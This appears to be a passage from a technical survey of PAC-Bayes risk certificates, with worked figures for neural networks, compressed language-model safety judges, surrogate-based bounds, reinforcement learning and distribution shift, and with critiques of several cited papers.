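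Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, extend many older bounds in this way. They use a different method for the Seeger bound, because the exponential of n·kl(r‖R) is not a product of one factor per example, as a gambler's wealth is. They apply a version of Ville's inequality for processes that run backwards in time, which requires dividing time into periods that double in length and giving each a share of δ. At n = 10,000 the formula uses 8,192, the largest power of two up to n, as its sample size and adds 5.8 nats, which raises the certificate to 5.3%. They also give a version with no extra penalty that holds at every sample size from a chosen n onwards, but its complexity term stays at the value for n as more data arrive.

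### Several kinds of error at once

A medical test's false alarms and missed diagnoses may have very different consequences. In *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2024) bound the KL divergence between the observed and true frequencies of all outcomes together. They present the bound in the abstract as the first of its kind, although Seeger's thesis had one of the same form. Their version has a smaller logarithmic term (12.2 nats instead of 21.4 for three outcomes in the running example), and they give a way to compute the inverse.

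With more than two outcomes, an upper limit makes sense only for a single number, such as the expected cost. Let u be the observed frequencies and ℓⱼ the cost of outcome j. The inverse becomes a constrained maximisation:

maximise Σⱼ ℓⱼvⱼ over the simplex, subject to Σⱼ uⱼ ln(uⱼ/vⱼ) ≤ ε.

If every uⱼ is positive and the losses ℓⱼ are not all equal, the solution has vⱼ proportional to uⱼ/(t − ℓⱼ) for some t above the largest loss. The divergence decreases as t grows, so bisection on t finds the value at which the divergence equals ε, however many outcomes there are.

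Suppose the 2% of errors in the running example are 1.5% false alarms, each with a loss of 1, and 0.5% misses, each with a loss of 3. The observed loss is 0.03 per example. The maximisation gives t = 3.81, with false alarms at 2.0% and misses at 2.3%, so the expected loss is at most 0.089. Applying the ordinary Seeger bound to the loss divided by 3 gives 0.097. The joint bound also covers all possible loss values simultaneously, so a hospital could revise them later without new data, whereas the Seeger bound requires them to be fixed in advance.

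The alternative is a separate Seeger bound for each outcome, with δ divided among them. Adams and colleagues compared this with the joint bound by the volume of the simplex region each leaves possible. The joint bound left a smaller volume on a two-class version of MNIST (0.0025 compared with 0.0028), but a slightly larger one on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images (0.0012 compared with 0.0011).

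## 2017 to 2026: certificates for neural networks and language models

Neural networks are a hard case for the Seeger bound. They often have more parameters than training examples, so training tends to move the posterior far from any prior chosen in advance. There is also no formula for the average error of a network with random weights. Most progress since 2017 has come from better priors and shorter descriptions of the trained network, and much less from tighter inequalities.

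### The procedure

For a network with a Gaussian posterior over its weights, the certificate takes five steps.

1. Fix the prior P, usually a Gaussian centred on randomly initialised weights, without using the n examples.
2. Train the posterior Q, which consists of a mean and a variance for each weight, by gradient descent on a bound. An error count has no useful gradient, so the training objective uses a smooth loss, typically a version of the cross-entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
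3. Freeze Q, draw N networks from it and average their error rates on the n examples. Call this average r̂.
4. Invert once for the sampling error: r̄ = kl⁻¹(r̂, ln(2/δ′)/N). With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws, the empirical Gibbs risk r is at most r̄.
5. Invert again for the Seeger bound. The certificate is kl⁻¹(r̄, ε).

The nesting is valid because the upper inverse increases with its first argument, so if r ≤ r̄, then R ≤ kl⁻¹(r, ε) ≤ kl⁻¹(r̄, ε). The certificate can fail only if the simulation's bound r ≤ r̄ or the theorem's bound R ≤ kl⁻¹(r, ε) does not hold, so its probability of failure is at most δ + δ′.

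The earlier example, with a simulated risk of exactly 2%, δ′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.04, used 150,000 networks. With fewer, the certificate is higher:

| Networks drawn | Upper limit on r | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 150,000 | 2.12% | 4.97% |

If r were known exactly and all of δ were available for the theorem, the certificate would be 4.79%. The first inversion is pessimistic because it treats each network's error rate as a random value of either 0 or 1, whereas networks drawn from one posterior usually have similar error rates.

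The Seeger bound holds for all posteriors at once, but the simulation's guarantee holds only for a posterior fixed before the networks are drawn. A team that simulates 20 trained posteriors and keeps the lowest certificate should therefore use δ′/20 for each, or draw new networks from the posterior it keeps. With 150,000 networks the correction is tiny because it adds 3 nats to a numerator that is divided by 150,000.

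### The first useful certificates

Langford and Caruana had tried this procedure on a very small network. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied it to networks of a realistic size in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images. One network had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 470,000 parameters, more than eight per image.

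They first trained the network in the ordinary way, then put Gaussian noise on the weights and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent on a Pinsker-type bound. The resulting Gibbs classifier had a test error of 3.4% and a certificate of 16.1%. Its divergence from the prior was about 5,100 nats, or 0.09 per example, which accounts for almost all of the gap between the two figures. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was vacuous, as a valid bound should be in that case.

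Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the closed-form bounds as training objectives and certified classifiers for all ten digits. With a prior centred on random weights, the lowest error bound they certified on MNIST was about 22%, for a convolutional network. Training the prior on half of the images lowered it to about 1.5%, a larger improvement than any refinement of the inequality has produced. On CIFAR-10, they certified an error bound of about 17% for a 15-layer convolutional network with a prior trained on 70% of the images.

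### Priors learned from part of the data

The prior must be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples. One can therefore train a prior on m of the n examples and compute the bound on the remaining n − m. The posterior may still use all n. The drawback is that both the empirical risk and ε are then computed from only n − m examples.

In the running example, suppose we train the prior on half of the data and the empirical risk on the other half is still 2%. The certificate then falls if the divergence drops from 100 nats to less than about 46. At 5 nats, the certificate would fall from 4.79% to 3.2%.

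Dziugaite and colleagues show that a prior that depends on part of the sample can be better than any prior fixed in advance, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. Their example is a linear classifier trained in one pass over 100 examples with shrinking step sizes, so the noise in the first few examples has a large effect on the final weights. Nobody can predict that noise, and the average value of their linear bound is provably above 1 if the prior doesn't depend on the data. It falls to about 0.15 when the prior may depend on the first 24 examples.

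Dziugaite and colleagues trained neural networks twice by stochastic gradient descent with the same random choices, once on all the data and once on an initial fraction. The two sets of final weights became more alike as the fraction grew. They then centred the prior on the weights from the partial run. For MNIST this gave an error bound of about 11%, compared with 46% for the best bound they knew of for such networks. Training to a lower error loosened the bound, apparently because the extra optimisation moves the weights in ways that cannot be predicted from the partial run.

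García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) object in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* that, on CIFAR-10, this method is equivalent to splitting the data into a training set and a held-out test set, with PAC-Bayes as an added complication. They argue that this is because the posterior stays very close to the prior and performs no better.

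More recent figures support them. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a prior on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training set, then trained a posterior with the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The average KL divergence of the posterior from the prior was 1.6 nats, about what it would be for choosing one of five equally likely networks. The network therefore learned almost nothing from the remaining images, which served mainly to test it. An exact binomial bound on a single network's error is simpler and tighter for this purpose.

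Dziugaite and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should use most of any extra data for training and keep a small part for a test. Their aim is to explain why a learning algorithm generalises, which a test result cannot do. This seems a fair defence of the method as a research tool. For certifying a product, a learned prior is worthwhile only if training on the remaining data clearly improves the classifier.

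### Training on the exact inverse

García-Pérez and colleagues avoided learned priors and tried to improve training instead. They trained on the upper inverse directly, computing gradients from its derivatives with respect to r and ε, and compared this with training on two closed forms. Their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 600 units each. All three objectives used a rescaled cross-entropy, and they computed the final certificates with the exact inverse.

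| Training objective | Divergence per example (nats) | Certificate for cross-entropy | Certificate for error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of Rivasplata and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.171 | 42.5% |
| r + ε + √(2rε) | 0.065 | 0.167 | 33.5% |
| Exact inverse | 0.052 | 0.165 | 35.6% |

The exact inverse did best, narrowly, on the loss it was trained on, but the second closed form did better on the error rate. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the closed form putting too little weight on the divergence, which happens to help when the target is the error rate, but the formulas do not support this explanation. At a cross-entropy of 0.058 and an ε of 0.053, close to the values for the exact inverse, a reduction of 0.01 in the empirical risk offsets an increase of 0.0117 in ε under the exact inverse but only 0.0096 under the closed form. The closed form should therefore have kept the posterior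 nearer to the prior, but it moved the posterior further from it. The cause may lie in the optimisation.

Their remedy for the mismatch between the two losses works in any case. The error rate was roughly proportional to the cross-entropy, so they estimated the ratio during training and used the scaled cross-entropy in place of the error rate in the gradient. This gave error-rate certificates of 32.5% for the exact inverse, 32.9% for r + ε + √(2rε) and 34.5% for the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues. When they also tuned a constant multiplier on the divergence term, all three objectives reached 31.5%, so the choice of training formula hardly matters if that constant is well chosen. The multiplier does not affect validity, because they compute the certificate after training from the unmodified theorem.

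On CIFAR-10 they used small convolutional networks. The best certificate, an error of at most 73.8%, was for a network with four layers and 9,946 parameters. Random guessing among the ten categories has an error of 90%. A four-layer network with 315,722 parameters got 75.8%. With five layers, only the exact inverse gave a useful certificate, 75.6%. With the two closed forms, the divergence went to zero, meaning the networks learned nothing. Larger networks had vacuous certificates under every objective.

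The abstract wrongly presents these as the first nonvacuous generalisation bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues had used a learned prior to obtain a bound of about 23% for a 20-layer residual network whose actual error was about 20%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained a bound of about 17%, also with a learned prior.

Restricting the claim to priors that use no data does not help either, because Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) had already reached about 58% with such a prior in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained networks in a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, rounded the result and counted the bits needed to encode it. The claim might still hold for Gaussian posteriors with a prior centred on random weights. That would be a much smaller achievement, though the comparison of training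 objectives is useful either way.

### Language models as judges

Compression also yields certificates for language models. Earlier certificates of this type covered a model's next-word predictions. Lamb and colleagues instead certified judges, models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They started from five existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on four public benchmarks.

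A prior over billions of weights would not give a useful bound if training changed them all. Lamb and colleagues freeze the original model and train only a small adapter, a set of numbers that modifies the frozen weights. They round these numbers and encode them as a string of bits. The prior gives an adapter with an L-bit description a probability of about 2^(−L), so the divergence is about L ln 2, plus a few nats to encode the length itself. Q puts all its probability on one adapter, so step 4 of the procedure is unnecessary.

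For an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers, the smallest adapter stores one 2-bit number per layer, or 64 bits in all. The usual rounding method adds a 16-bit scale factor for each layer, another 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues use one scale factor for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80, or from 399 nats to 55. This saving matters because, with only 792 examples, 399 nats would make any certificate very loose.

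The next table gives the range over the five judges for the most compact adapter, with δ = 0.05. The last column is for LoRA, a standard, much larger kind of adapter.

| Benchmark | Examples | Certificate | Test error | Test error with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
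| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are within about two percentage points of the test error. But the more accurate LoRA judges have vacuous certificates on every benchmark. Even on BeaverTails, their descriptions take at least 800,000 bits, or about 550,000 nats, which is more than one nat per example. Getting a non-vacuous certificate means accepting a less accurate judge, and on the small benchmarks the loss of accuracy is considerable.

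The best amount of compression depends on the sample size n. Rounding to 2 bits instead of 4 shortens the description but adds errors. On average, it lowered the certificates on the two small benchmarks and raised them on the two large ones, where saving a few dozen nats barely changes the bound after division by n.

The comparison by Lamb and colleagues suggests that not needing held-out data is only a modest benefit, although they present it as a main one. Holding out about 10% of the two small benchmarks, or about 1% of Aegis, was enough for a test set bound to match the PAC-Bayes certificate. Ten per cent of Egida is 79 examples. If a LoRA judge made 8 errors on them, in line with its test error, inverting the binary KL would give a limit of 20.4%, far below 36%.

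### Why the Hoeffding-type bound did well

Lamb and colleagues computed their certificates from Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' version of Catoni's bound, which holds for all c at once. The minimum of this bound over c equals the upper inverse, so they did not plot the two separately. The Hoeffding-type bounds were looser by 1.5 percentage points on average. The bounds of Thiemann and colleagues and of Rivasplata and colleagues were looser by 6.9 points.

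In the running example the order is reversed, with 9.4% from the Pinsker form and 5.4% from the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues. The error levels explain the 6.9-point difference better than the penalty that Lamb and colleagues attribute it to. The Pinsker form is the tighter of the two when the resulting limit is above 25%, as it is for many of the certificates in this study. The penalty grows with the square root of the divergence per example, and it cannot be the reason because the Hoeffding-type bounds have the same kind of penalty.

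Two illustrative cases show the effect. The first gives a certificate close to those on Egida, and the second is closer to BeaverTails.

| Bound | r = 0.15, ε = 0.1 | r = 0.165, ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse, or Catoni form with the best c | 34.9% | 17.7% |
| Pinsker form | 37.4% | 18.1% |
| Rivasplata and colleagues | 45.0% | 17.8% |

With a large sample and a limit below 25%, the usual order returns, but the differences are too small to affect an average much. The large differences all come from loose certificates, where the Pinsker form does well.

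The study's certificates could also be slightly tighter. Each posterior is a single adapter from a countable list, so a weighted union bound applies, with ln(1/δ) replacing the larger logarithm needed for general posteriors. On Egida, this would remove 3.7 nats and lower the certificates by about half a percentage point.

### Certifying a network through a surrogate

If an accurate network is too complex to certify, one can certify a simpler network and measure how often the two disagree. Whenever the accurate network errs, either the simpler one also errs or the two give different answers. The accurate network's risk is therefore at most the simpler network's risk plus the probability of disagreement. Bazinet and colleagues build their certificates on this inequality. Counting disagreements requires only unlabeled inputs that were not used in training, and exact binomial inversion turns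 the count into an upper bound on the probability of disagreement.

Their targets were a convolutional network for MNIST with a test error of 0.5% and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%. The certificates hold with probability 0.99.

| Surrogate | MNIST: surrogate | MNIST: target | CIFAR-10: surrogate | CIFAR-10: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian posterior with a learned prior | 2.3% | 4.8% | 14.0% | 28.1% |
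| Compressed adapter | 2.5% | 3.5% | 20.2% | 35.1% |

Older bounds that apply to unmodified networks gave nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, one based on the size of the weights exceeded 10²¹%, and one based on partitioning the inputs gave 90.6%. The 28.1% bound improves on both, though half of it is disagreement. The paper's best results, 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10, came from training a surrogate on a random subset of the data and certifying it with a test set bound on the rest.

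The method makes sense only when labels are scarce. With 9,000 labelled held-out images and an error rate of 5.8% on them, inverting the binary KL would directly certify that the CIFAR-10 target's true error is at most about 6.6%.

A second use of the limit on disagreement needs no certified surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with versions whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. In the best settings the limit was about 2%, so rounding can have raised the error rate by at most about two percentage points, whatever that error rate is.

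### Reinforcement learning

Tasdighi and colleagues certify predictions of how well simulated robots will perform. They trained controllers for five walking and running tasks, froze them, and recorded 100 episodes with each. On these data they fitted a network that predicts the controller's discounted return, which is its future reward with later rewards counted less. The certificate bounds the squared error of these predictions, but not the probability that a robot falls.

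With so few episodes, setting data aside for a prior is expensive. Tasdighi and colleagues use a recursive method published by Wu and colleagues in 2024, which divides the data into T parts and trains a sequence of posteriors, each serving as the prior for the next. For a factor κ below 1, the risk of the posterior at step t is

R(Qₜ) = [R(Qₜ) − κ·R(Qₜ₋₁)] + κ·R(Qₜ₋₁).

The bound from the previous step covers the last term. A split-kl bound covers the bracketed term, which tends to vary little because the two posteriors make similar predictions. Each step has failure probability δ/T. The earlier data still contribute to the final bound because each step uses the bound from the one before.

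Six steps gave tighter certificates than two in most cases. On the humanoid task, six steps did about as well as ordinary bounds with twice the data. For fully trained controllers, the correlation between certificate and test error was above 0.9 in almost all tasks. For barely trained controllers on the one-legged hopper, the correlation was 0.4 with an ordinary bound and 0.65 with six steps. One reservation is that consecutive moments of an episode are strongly correlated, and Tasdighi and colleagues reduce this dependence by thinning the data but do not remove it.

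### One drawn network

In the MNIST experiments of García-Pérez and colleagues, the certificate applied to the Gibbs classifier, which had a test error of 19.7% when trained on the exact inverse. The network at the posterior mean had a lower test error, 11.0%, but the certificate did not cover it.

A **disintegrated bound** covers a single network h that someone draws from Q once and then keeps. Lemire Paquin and colleagues credit the general framework to Viallard and colleagues (2021), and Catoni's bound for a single draw is an earlier case. In its Seeger form, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

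kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The proof is shorter than Seeger's and needs neither convexity nor a change of measure that holds for every Q. As before, D(h) is kl(r(h)‖R(h)). The average of (P(h)/Q(h))·e^(n·D(h)) over draws from Q is at most the average of e^(n·D(h)) over draws from P. The mean of the first average over samples is therefore at most 2√n, and the bound follows from Markov's inequality.

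The log ratio replaces the divergence, which is the log ratio's average over Q. For two Gaussians with the same covariance and a divergence of 100 nats, the log ratio has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 nats, across draws. In the running example, a draw whose log ratio is one standard deviation above the mean would raise the certificate from 4.79% to 5.0%, if that network also made errors on 2% of the sample. But the user can count the errors of the one network exactly, without simulation. As with Catoni's version, the user may not draw several networks and keep the best one.

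The drawn network is still noisy. Older work certifies the network at the posterior mean using margins or, for a convex loss, Jensen's inequality, but margin losses are difficult to train on and the losses of neural networks are not convex in the weights. Lemire Paquin and colleagues consider the difference in risk between the mean network and the Gibbs classifier. They use the smoothness of the network and the loss to bound how much this difference can change from the sample to new data. All the extra terms vanish as n grows, but the method requires a smooth loss, so it does not bound the error rate itself.

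### When the deployment data differ

If deployment data come from a different distribution than the sample, the inequality may still hold for the error rate on the sample's distribution, but that is no longer the error rate that matters. If 5% of the inputs to the classifier in the running example came from a new source on which it is always wrong, its error rate could be as high as 0.95 × 4.79% + 5%, or 9.6%. This increase could not be detected from the original sample.

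Averages over several sources have the same weakness. The Egida responses come from ten language models, and Lamb and colleagues note that the certificate for the mixture does not transfer to any one of them. If ten models contributed equally, one model could have an error rate of 50% even with a certificate of 5% for the mixture. Jailbreak attempts and other hostile prompts do not by themselves invalidate a certificate, as long as they are as common in the sample as in deployment.

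The proof also fails to apply if the frozen model, which is part of the prior, was pretrained on any of the n examples. Pretraining on similar data is allowed. Lamb and colleagues are not aware of any overlap between their benchmarks and the training data of the judges they started from, but this is hard to check for public benchmarks.

After a change of distribution, the adapter can stay the same, and recomputing its certificate takes one pass over a newly labelled sample. Because that sample was not used to choose the adapter, a test set bound is enough, and it has no divergence term. For a judge that made 75 errors on 500 new examples, the upper bound on the true error would be 19.2% with δ = 0.05.
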